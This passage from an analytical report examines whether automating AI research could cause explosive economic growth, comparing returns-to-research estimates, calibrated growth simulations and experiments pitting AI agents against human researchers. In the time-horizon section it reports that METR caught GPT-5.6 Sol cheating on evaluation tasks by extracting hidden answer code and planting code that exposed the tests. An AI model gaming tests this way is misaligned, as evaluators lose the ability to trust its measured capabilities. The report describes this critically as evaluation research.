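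The cut by two thirds depends on an elasticity of substitution σ of exactly 1 between computing and researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, work out the other cases. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely replace computing, and the ordinary condition of r above 1 applies again. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. According to Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ range from fixed proportions, where no substitution is possible, to easy substitution. The data therefore don't settle which case applies.

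A value of σ below 1 could still allow a large speed-up before the limit matters. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example, corresponding to σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

Better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, which Eth and Davidson give as a reason to doubt the whole argument about fixed computing. If an efficiency gain halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then double, and the condition returns to r above 1 whatever the value of σ. This argument holds as long as experiments of a given size stay useful. If researchers learn mainly from experiments as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs always use all the available computing, greater efficiency won't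 increase the number of experiments.

OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, so researchers can learn something about large models from small experiments. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales, and that most software progress may come from better data. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have fewer chances to find gains that depend on scale, because they would never reach a new scale.

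Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 once hardware stops growing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) goes through the adjustments one at a time, starting from the 2024 estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models (doubles r) | 2.8 |
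| Fine-tuning, prompting and supporting software improve too | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer reach new hardware scales with easy gains left | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

For the fifth row, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16 because Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it considered only the efficiency of reaching one fixed level of performance. For the last row, they assume that software could become about ten orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching a physical limit, where r must be zero. They reduce r by 0.17 for each tenfold gain and expect three such gains by 2030.

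The upward adjustments nearly triple r and the downward ones cut it by 70%, so it ends close to where it started. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes the chance of a value above 1 just under 60%. That probability depends on the adjustments, several of which are guesses. The most important disagreement with Ho and Whitfill is over fixed computing, for which Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter instead of two thirds. Reducing it by two thirds, with the other adjustments unchanged, would give a final r of about 0.5.

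### Telling λ and β apart

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, but not their separate values. An economy with λ = 1 and β = 3 grows at the same rate as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5. To separate them, researchers need data from periods when research effort changed abruptly, because the duplication penalty affects progress immediately, while the growing difficulty of ideas slows progress only as technology advances.

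The ratio r determines whether automated research accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on both λ and β. At r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, but 84% as long if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

Direct estimates of the two exponents vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of λ from earlier studies that range from 0.10 to 0.85. Estimates of the exponent on existing technology, 1−β, range from 0.02 to 1.44, so β lies between −0.44 and 0.98. Negative values of β would mean that ideas are getting easier to find. Two meta-analyses cited by Erdil and colleagues suggest fairly strong duplication and only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas.

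Sometimes the data can't show that research matters. Erdil and colleagues propose that including a measure of research effort in a model should at least predict progress better than setting λ to zero. Often no available measure passes this test. Failing it doesn't mean that research has no effect, because a model with only a time trend can fit about as well when effort and technology both rise smoothly.

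### What counts as research effort

Estimating r requires matching a field's progress to the researchers who caused it, which can be impossible. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out whose research to count, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed. They published the cases where they trusted the match, but fields with such clear boundaries and good records may not be typical of research in general.

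Chess has a milder version of the problem. One could count only the people working on leading chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count starts from almost nothing and grows much faster, which makes r look lower. Ideas also spread between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around layers of a neural network, which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers would leave out. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic work could raise r for language models, since universities have probably expanded their research more slowly than AI companies have. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in one sector as making research in others more productive, so an r estimated for one field alone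 can miss part of the feedback that follows automation.

Changes in researcher quality can also bias these estimates. As a field grows, it may have to hire people who are less suited to research than those already there. According to Erdil and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu (2023) argue that even dividing research spending by wages may not correct for this, because the last researcher hired can be less productive than the average one. When this happens, effective research effort grows more slowly than measured effort, and some of the apparent decline in returns comes from who is hired rather than from the difficulty of the ideas.

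For machines, this part of the decline need not apply, because the millionth copy of an AI model is as capable as the first. The correction could be decisive for AI software, where estimates are close to the threshold. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns would rise to about 1.2 if effective effort at AI laboratories grew 10% more slowly than their staff numbers. The correction would matter much less for the whole economy. If research effort grows at 5.3% a year and average quality falls by 1% a year, r rises only from 0.32 to 0.40. It would reach 1 only if the average researcher became half as productive every 19 years, which is hard to believe.

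### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea?

The measure of output is just as questionable, because economists don't observe an economy's level of technology directly. They calculate total factor productivity instead, and the result depends on how they value education, machinery and much else. If part of the measured productivity gain came from moving workers and capital to better uses, ideas contributed less growth than estimated, and r is even lower than 0.32.

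In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Fort and colleagues dispute that ideas have become harder to find. The economy-wide method combines two steps, researchers producing ideas and firms turning those ideas into growth. If firms adopt new ideas more slowly, or each idea reaches fewer customers, measured research productivity falls even if researchers are finding as many good ideas as before.

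Many of the older studies with β below 1 counted patents, which measure ideas more closely than growth, so the large gap between their estimates and 3.1 fits this view. This support is weak because patents differ enormously in value, and changes in patent law can alter their number without any change in research.

If the difficulty lies mainly in turning ideas into growth, an economy-wide β of 3.1 understates how useful machine researchers would be at finding ideas. An AI laboratory improving its own software could benefit almost at once, because it can use its discoveries without waiting for customers or other firms. The wider economy would still have to adopt the ideas, and adding researchers, human or machine, would not by itself speed up adoption.

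## Calibrated simulations of the threshold and the acceleration

Each historical estimate of r covers one field, but machine researchers depend on several. Better software lets the same chips run more of them, better chips make each one cheaper, and a richer economy can buy more chips. A calibrated simulation puts these links into one growth model, sets the parameters to match measured data, and runs the model forward. Two simulations from 2026 give very different results. In one, technology becomes infinite within six years of a burst of automation. In the central scenario of the other, automation speeds up growth so slowly that output per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend.

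### Why feedback loops add up

In the model from Davidson and colleagues, links between research sectors create a technological feedback loop. Higher output also funds more research, which creates an economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A stripped-down version with only software and hardware research shows why the loops add up. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so that the supply of machine researchers grows at a rate g_M equal to the growth of software efficiency plus the growth of chip performance. Machines do a share f of the work in each field, people do the rest, and σ is 1. A 1% rise in the supply of machine researchers then raises research effort by f percent, and the field's technology eventually rises by r times that. Adding the two fields gives

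g_M = (f_S r_S + f_H r_H) g_M + the contribution of human researchers

where S stands for software and H for hardware. The sum in brackets is the feedback strength. If it is 0.5, a 1% increase in machine researchers eventually produces another 0.5%, which produces another 0.25%, and the total approaches 2%. If the feedback strength is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth is explosive. The economic loop adds a further term to the sum, since higher output buys more chips.

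Davidson and colleagues calculate how much of research machines would have to take over:

| Where machines take over research tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All sectors | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | Borderline |

These thresholds fit the simple sum well. A threshold of 20% for hardware alone implies a feedback strength of 5 if machines did all hardware research, and Bloom and colleagues' data give the same value of r for chips. Adding software lowers the threshold to 17%, which implies a total of about 6, so software contributes about 1 and is therefore at the borderline on its own. Adding the rest of the economy lowers the threshold to 13%, which implies a total of 7.7, so the rest of the economy contributes a little under 2.

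Growth also rises sharply before the threshold. With strengths of 1 and 5 and a fixed number of chips, automating 10% of software and hardware research would make long-run technological growth 2.25 times as fast as with people alone. At 15% it would be 8.5 times as fast, and at 17% no steady rate exists. A small error in measuring the automated share could therefore change the prediction from moderate to explosive growth.

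Chip designers have used software for decades to lay out circuits and check them for errors. If that software already does a fifth of the work in hardware research, the low thresholds imply that chip progress should have been accelerating, but it has not. Design software may do less than a fifth of the work once manufacturing research is included. Or the tasks may complement one another more than a σ of 1 allows, in which case the thresholds are too low.

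### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. They assume that machines take over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that technology becomes infinite.

In the simple sum, software contributes 1, hardware contributes 0.25 (5% of 5) and the rest of the economy about 0.09. The total is 1.34, so the modest automation outside software takes the economy clearly past the threshold of 1. If r for software were 0.7, the total would still be slightly above 1, but at 0.6 it would fall below. Historical estimates of r for software, adjusted for fixed computing, go as low as about 0.4, so the data don't rule out either outcome.

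The six years also depend on how fast AI is improving at the start. In a model like this, halving every initial rate of progress doubles the time to the singularity, to twelve years. The simulation counts the years from the full automation of software research, which it takes as given, so it does not forecast a calendar date.

### When research tasks complement one another

If σ equals 1, machines keep the same influence on research however cheap they become. If tasks are complements (σ below 1), that influence shrinks as machines get cheaper, because the tasks they perform become a tiny share of research costs.

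Suppose machines account for 17% of research costs, σ is 0.5, and the supply of machine researchers grows tenfold. If machines take over no further tasks, their cost share falls to about 2%. The feedback strength in software and hardware research then falls from about 1 to 0.12, so growth can't keep accelerating.

Machines can keep their influence by taking over more tasks. If they do half the tasks at the start, they need to do about 76% by the time their supply has grown tenfold, or 83% at σ = 0.3. Davidson and colleagues therefore conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

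Fully automating software research avoids the problem in software, where no human tasks remain, but not in the other sectors. If those sectors have σ = 0.5 and automate no further, their contribution falls from 0.34 to about 0.03 after a tenfold increase in machine researchers. Acceleration then depends almost entirely on software's own strength. If that were 0.9, growth would stop accelerating once the supply of machine researchers had risen about three and a half times.

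Tadepalli estimates that both of his conditions held in 49% of draws. This estimate concerns the same question, because his capability condition is a requirement on the speed of automation. Davidson and colleagues also model hardware and the rest of the economy, which Tadepalli holds fixed.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how fast automation has advanced in the United States. They had an AI model list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could in principle perform, and then estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. In the private business sector, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, firms automated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in computers and electronics.

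After adjusting for labour's share of income, Jones and Tonetti find that the effective productivity of labour rose by 2.3% a year. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year moves people to fewer tasks, which adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points, to that growth. This is slightly more than the full 2.3%, so the baseline for people's own improvement and everything else is −0.1% a year.

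This calculation depends heavily on the AI model's answers. If automation was actually half as fast, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of more than 3, and in the software industry they improved more slowly than people. Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their January version, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure the error. Repetition will show whether the answers are consistent, but consistent answers could still be wrong.

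The results also depend on σ. At σ = 0.5, stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated 134% of later productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. At σ = 0.1, it would have eliminated 57%. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They also cite the share of income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. With σ above 1, that share should have risen.

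A low σ also limits what very good machines can achieve at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, unlimited productivity at them multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of the economy. Unlimited productivity at all cognitive tasks would raise output by less than 20% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5, but more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

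These figures exclude the later effects of cheap software. If the software designs better chips or robots, machines can take over tasks outside the original 2%, and the formula no longer applies. Jones and Tonetti therefore use a separate model for the long run.

### Why growth accelerates, and why slowly

In that model, the economy spends part of its output on research, and ideas make both machines and people more productive. Better machines lead to more automation, which raises output and pays for more research. The same automation helps produce both goods and ideas.

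Whether this loop explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti write as Φ (phi), which plays the same part as the feedback strength above:

Φ = r × [θ_ℓ + θ_k × s/(1 − s)]

Here θ_k and θ_ℓ are the percentage improvements in machines and people from a 1% increase in ideas, and s is capital's long-run share of income. They take λ = 1 and β = 3, which gives r = 1/3. In the calibration to the private business sector, θ_k is 4.13, θ_ℓ is 0.5 and s is about 0.36, so the bracket is about 2.8 and Φ is 0.95.

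Because Φ is below 1, growth approaches a steady rate of Φn/(1 − Φ). With the population growing at 1% a year, that is 19% a year. Growth accelerates because it starts at 2%, far below this rate. But the approach is extremely slow when Φ is close to 1, and in the March 2026 version growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. The 19% means little, since a Φ of 0.90 would give 9% and a Φ of 1 or more would give no steady rate.

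Some of the rise to 2.5% may not come from the feedback loop. To match past growth, the model includes a separate drag on productivity of 0.6% a year, which Jones and Tonetti assume slowly fades to zero. If the drag disappeared completely, growth would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, slightly more than the whole increase by 2075. The share of the acceleration that comes from automation therefore depends on how much of the drag has faded by then.

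In the other calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. A 1% increase in ideas then makes machines about 10% better, and Φ rises to 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Tasks that people keep for ever make little difference at first. Jones and Tonetti compare three cases, in which machines eventually do every task, people keep a share that shrinks towards zero, or people keep 3% of tasks for ever. At the historical pace of automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. They separate only when machines run out of tasks to take over. From then on, permanent human tasks limit growth to the rate at which people improve. With σ = 0.3, unlimited productivity at 95% of all tasks would multiply output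 by only about 3.6.

The projections have changed with each version of the paper. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Φ was above 1, and growth eventually reached at least 5% a year in every scenario. The March version lowered the 2060 figure to 13% and put Φ below 1. The two versions give similar paths for the next few decades, although growth is explosive in only one of them. Data from those decades would therefore do little to show which is right.

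Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) give a gain of 15%, up from 13% in the March version. Growth in the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", is up to 13% a year instead of just under 10%. A July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates the 13% growth rate to 2040 and reports that the paper now uses σ = 0.2.

### Where the two simulations differ

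Davidson and colleagues simulate what follows if machines do all software research, and Jones and Tonetti what follows if automation continues along its historical path or along that of the computer industry. The results do not contradict each other, and four assumptions explain why their dates are so far apart.

The elasticity of substitution has a large effect even within Jones and Tonetti's own model. They give a shortcut that links Φ to measured data:

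Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

where x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the growth of total output. The table applies it to several values of σ and x.

| Tasks automated each year (x) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the measured rate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
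| 4% (computers) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

At the historical pace, σ = 0.3 puts the economy almost exactly at the threshold, and σ = 0.5 well above it. Davidson and colleagues' basic thresholds correspond to σ = 1, for which this shortcut has no finite value. A modest change in one uncertain parameter would make Jones and Tonetti's central scenario explosive too, though probably still slow to start, so that scenario is not evidence that explosive growth is unlikely.

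The speed of automation matters about as much. Raising it from 1.7% to 4% a year roughly doubles Φ at every value of σ in the table. At 1.7%, the human share of tasks halves every 41 years, and at 4% it halves every 17. If the AI model overestimated past automation by a factor of two, the historical scenario falls well short of the threshold unless σ is high.

The starting shock explains most of the difference in dates. Jones and Tonetti's economy moves smoothly from its past trend, while software research in Davidson and colleagues' simulation becomes fully automated all at once. If people still do 19% of the tasks in software research, as they do in private business as a whole, cutting that share to 1% would take about 170 years at the historical pace and 74 years at the pace of the computer industry. The six-year simulation doesn't include the time this transition would take.

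Hardware feedback makes less difference than the published parameters suggest. Davidson and colleagues treat hardware research as a separate sector with r of about 5, whereas Jones and Tonetti apply r = 1/3 to all ideas. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, each 1% increase in ideas improves machines by much more than 1%. Doubling cumulative research effort eventually produces about 1.4 doublings of machine productivity in the historical calibration and 3.3 in the computer calibration, which is not far from 5. However, their model has no group of fields that pulls ahead of the rest, since all research benefits from the same automation at the same time.

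Bayesian Investor thinks both of their scenarios are too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, after which the remaining bottlenecks would be inputs such as energy, and σ between human and machine tasks would stop mattering. This is the right point to dispute, but his evidence is thin. He extrapolates from benchmarks of cognitive work and a few demonstrations of robot dexterity, and the factory robots available now are often slower than the workers they replace. His complaint about the data is stronger, because Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them.

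### A critical level of automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a different kind of threshold, in the economy as a whole. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can do. In the model, tasks differ in complexity and machines take over the simplest first. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour.

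While machines can do only a few tasks, capital crowds into those tasks and people are scarce in the rest, so wages are high. As machines become able to do more, capital spreads out and people concentrate on what is left. At some point every task receives the same effort. With K units of capital and L units of labour, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

K/(K + L)

Past this critical level, people are no longer a bottleneck, even if tasks are strong complements. Some people work on tasks that machines could do equally well, a worker earns what a machine earns, and output rises in proportion to capital and labour combined.

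With nine units of capital for each unit of labour, the critical level is 90%. If capital then accumulates to 19 units, the level rises to 95%. Capital accumulation can therefore raise the critical level faster than automation advances, so an economy that has crossed it can later fall back below it. Korinek and Suh's scenarios assume that AGI arrives after 5 years, after 20 years, or never. The model uses these assumptions to work out wages and output, so they add no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

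The critical level also helps explain why Jones and Tonetti's acceleration is so slow. Their machines become much better at the tasks they already do, which has the same effect as an increase in K. The critical level keeps rising, and the remaining human tasks stay scarce.

In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investment determines when tasks are automated, rather than a fixed timetable. Companies invest in computing, which together with better software expands the range of tasks that AI can do. Automation then raises output, which pays for more computing. The date of full automation depends most on how much computing the modeller thinks it requires. Raising that requirement by a factor of 1,000 delays full automation by three years if effective computing grows tenfold a year, and by more than six years if it grows threefold. Nobody knows the requirement, so GATE is more useful for comparing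 scenarios than for predicting a date.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Model estimates the date of an early stage of the process. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The modellers project the date largely from the growth of time horizons, then simulate how faster coding affects later AI progress.

In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* of April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave different forecasters' medians for the automated coder, mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both dates had moved earlier, chiefly because time horizons were growing faster, with a doubling time that the update put at 4 to 4.5 months. A change in the doubling time has a large effect on a long extrapolation. If the automated coder is ten doublings away, it takes five years to arrive with a doubling time of six months, and three years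 and four months with a doubling time of four months.

An automated coder would not by itself produce the shock assumed in the six-year simulation. People would still choose research questions, design experiments and judge the results, and the experiments would still need computing power. If coding makes up half the work of software research, software would contribute 0.5 to the simple sum instead of 1. Together with 5% automation elsewhere, the total would be 0.84, so growth would speed up but not explode. The time between the automated coder and fully automated software research therefore matters as much as the date the automated coder arrives. That time depends heavily on research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats separately from coding.

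### Ordinary work or research?

Research is central to all these models, except in Korinek and Suh's main scenarios, which work through production. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research deserves less attention, because most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work across the economy, both before and after AI can do everything a researcher does.

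The argument starts from the small contribution of formal research to past growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that private research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI uses a separate estimate to add roughly another 0.2 points for public research. The total of 0.4 points is half of the growth in total factor productivity and about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half of the 1.9%, and much of the rest came from better management, practical experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

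Epoch AI then compares elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity is about 0.6 for labour and about a fifth of that, or 0.12, for research. Doubling the economy's effective labour would raise output by 52%, while doubling research would raise it by 9%. Even with the parameters from Bloom and colleagues, who credit research with all productivity growth, the research elasticity is about 0.3 and doubling research would raise output by 23%.

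But this comparison leaves out the cost of each doubling. The economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so doubling all labour takes about 20 times as many machine workers. Doubling research labour has a fifth of the effect at a twentieth of the cost, so an extra dollar of research labour adds about four times as much to output as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. If a third of the effect of research comes from equipment, the extra dollar of research labour still adds nearly three times as much. On Epoch AI's own numbers, then, society would gain more by giving the first machine workers to research.

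Companies might not do that, because most of the benefit of research goes to other people. A firm keeps the savings from automating its customer service, but rivals soon use its discoveries. Epoch AI also makes this point, which is probably the strongest reason to expect AI companies to earn most of their money from ordinary work. But we can't infer from it which use of AI would accelerate growth more.

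Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six need reasoning alone. Among the five most important tasks, only one does. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. AI able to do all of these could also do most other jobs, so broad automation should come before fully automated research. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, where most of the work happens on a computer. The six-year simulation needs full automation only in AI research.

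Epoch AI doubts that progress in software research alone would accelerate explosively either. Software efficiency and the computing used for experiments have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.7, an estimate for capital and labour in US manufacturing, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. Epoch AI acknowledges that its choice of 0.7 is a guess by analogy.

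An elasticity of 0.12 is less of an obstacle to acceleration in models with strong research feedback, because it is an average over all research, most of which does nothing to increase the supply of machine researchers. Chip and software research do increase it, and even a small sector can have a large effect if its gains provide it with more researchers. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 17% of those two fields is enough for explosive growth, even though they make up a tiny part of the economy. But this result depends on high returns in hardware. Gains in chip performance reach researchers only after someone builds the chips, which requires factories, power stations and construction workers. If machines don't take over much of that work, the hardware loop runs at the speed of ordinary industry.

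So the two sides disagree mainly about the order of events. Epoch AI also expects growth to accelerate eventually, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, but only after waves of automation in ordinary jobs, which everyone will notice. In the six-year simulation, most of the economy has changed very little when the acceleration starts.

| Model | Substitution between tasks | What drives automation | Result or date |
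|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | σ = 1 fits the basic thresholds; complements need continued automation | All software research and 5% of other research automated by assumption | Infinite technology within six years of the shock |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace (March 2026) | σ = 0.3 | Cheaper machines, starting at 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | Output 13% above trend by 2060; growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
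| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace (March 2026) | σ = 0.3 | Cheaper machines, starting at about 4% of remaining tasks a year | Growth near 10% by 2040; infinite income before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |
| Korinek and Suh | Tasks are complements | Assumed timetable for AI's abilities | AGI after 5 or 20 years, or never, by assumption |
| GATE | Set by the modeller | Investment in computing | Depends on the computing that full automation requires |
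| AI Futures Model (April 2026) | Coding, research taste and computing treated separately | Growth of time horizons | Automated coder: medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |

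## Experiments comparing AI with human researchers

The simulations assume or project how much research machines can do more cheaply than people, but experiments can measure parts of this directly. In 2026, AI agents look cheaper than people at improving a score that a computer can calculate, provided that testing each idea takes minutes or hours. There is no sign yet that they have passed the cost threshold for open-ended research questions. The largest trial so far of AI in laboratory bench work did not show a benefit, but it used models from mid-2025 that are now well out of date.

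### From RE-Bench to the developer trials

RE-Bench (2024) was an early direct comparison. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven machine-learning engineering problems that agents and human experts attempt under time limits, with a program scoring the results. The agents of 2024 outperformed the experts under short time limits but fell behind under long ones. The apple-picking model predicts this pattern, and Cunningham and Shetty express the same limit in working time, estimating it at about a week's worth of improvements.

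METR's 2025 trial tested people working with AI rather than AI working alone. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial paid developers $150 an hour, so allowing AI added nearly $29 in labor costs to a task that would have taken an hour without it, even before counting the price of the tools.

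The results of a follow-up that began in August 2025 are less clear. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most were missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one mentioned avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*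 (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If the missing tasks were like those, adding them would change the average only modestly, but the 20-hour example suggests that some were quite different.

Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in the first trial. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups are different and value is not the same as speed, but they are a good reason to discount self-reports, including those in laboratories' own figures. METR's staff,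 who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Time horizons at the edge of the test

Time horizons measure what AI can do without human help. METR's suite contains over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimates depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and testing software in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, the figure Tadepalli uses.

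In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible results, because the time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass.

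| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR calls none of the three figures robust. It had already said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and in May it could only say that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was above that level.

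Of the three figures, 11.3 hours is the most useful for the cost threshold, because a laboratory gains nothing from a program that passes its tests by reading the answers. This figure could still understate what the model can do, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

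A more recent paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, measures a narrower ability, which is how long a task OpenAI's model can do without first writing out its reasoning. It uses the tasks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*, and estimates roughly 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted only that the figure could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The result can't be compared with METR's hours, because agents doing research normally write out their reasoning and use tools. GPT-6 Astra also solved nearly all of the tasks, so this test is also becoming too easy to measure further progress.

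### Agents with a score to improve

The most direct comparison of costs comes from research on AI safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and get a score. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. A method was disqualified if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

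The agents improved the score on all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of the agents' lead is therefore luck, because the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours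 to beat the human ideas. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas after seeing the scores, and would include researchers from leading AI companies, who may well be stronger.

The agents were much cheaper than the researchers, even allowing for considerable unfairness in the comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher earned $150 an hour. At those rates, an agent costs less even if it needs 37 hours to do what a person does in one. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, while a researcher working for the full eight hours costs $1,200. The $128 excludes the initial literature review and the chips used for training. Assuming each agent kept a $4-an-hour chip busy the whole time, the cost would double to $256.

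The agents also didn't seem to need people to suggest a research direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. But the agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature.

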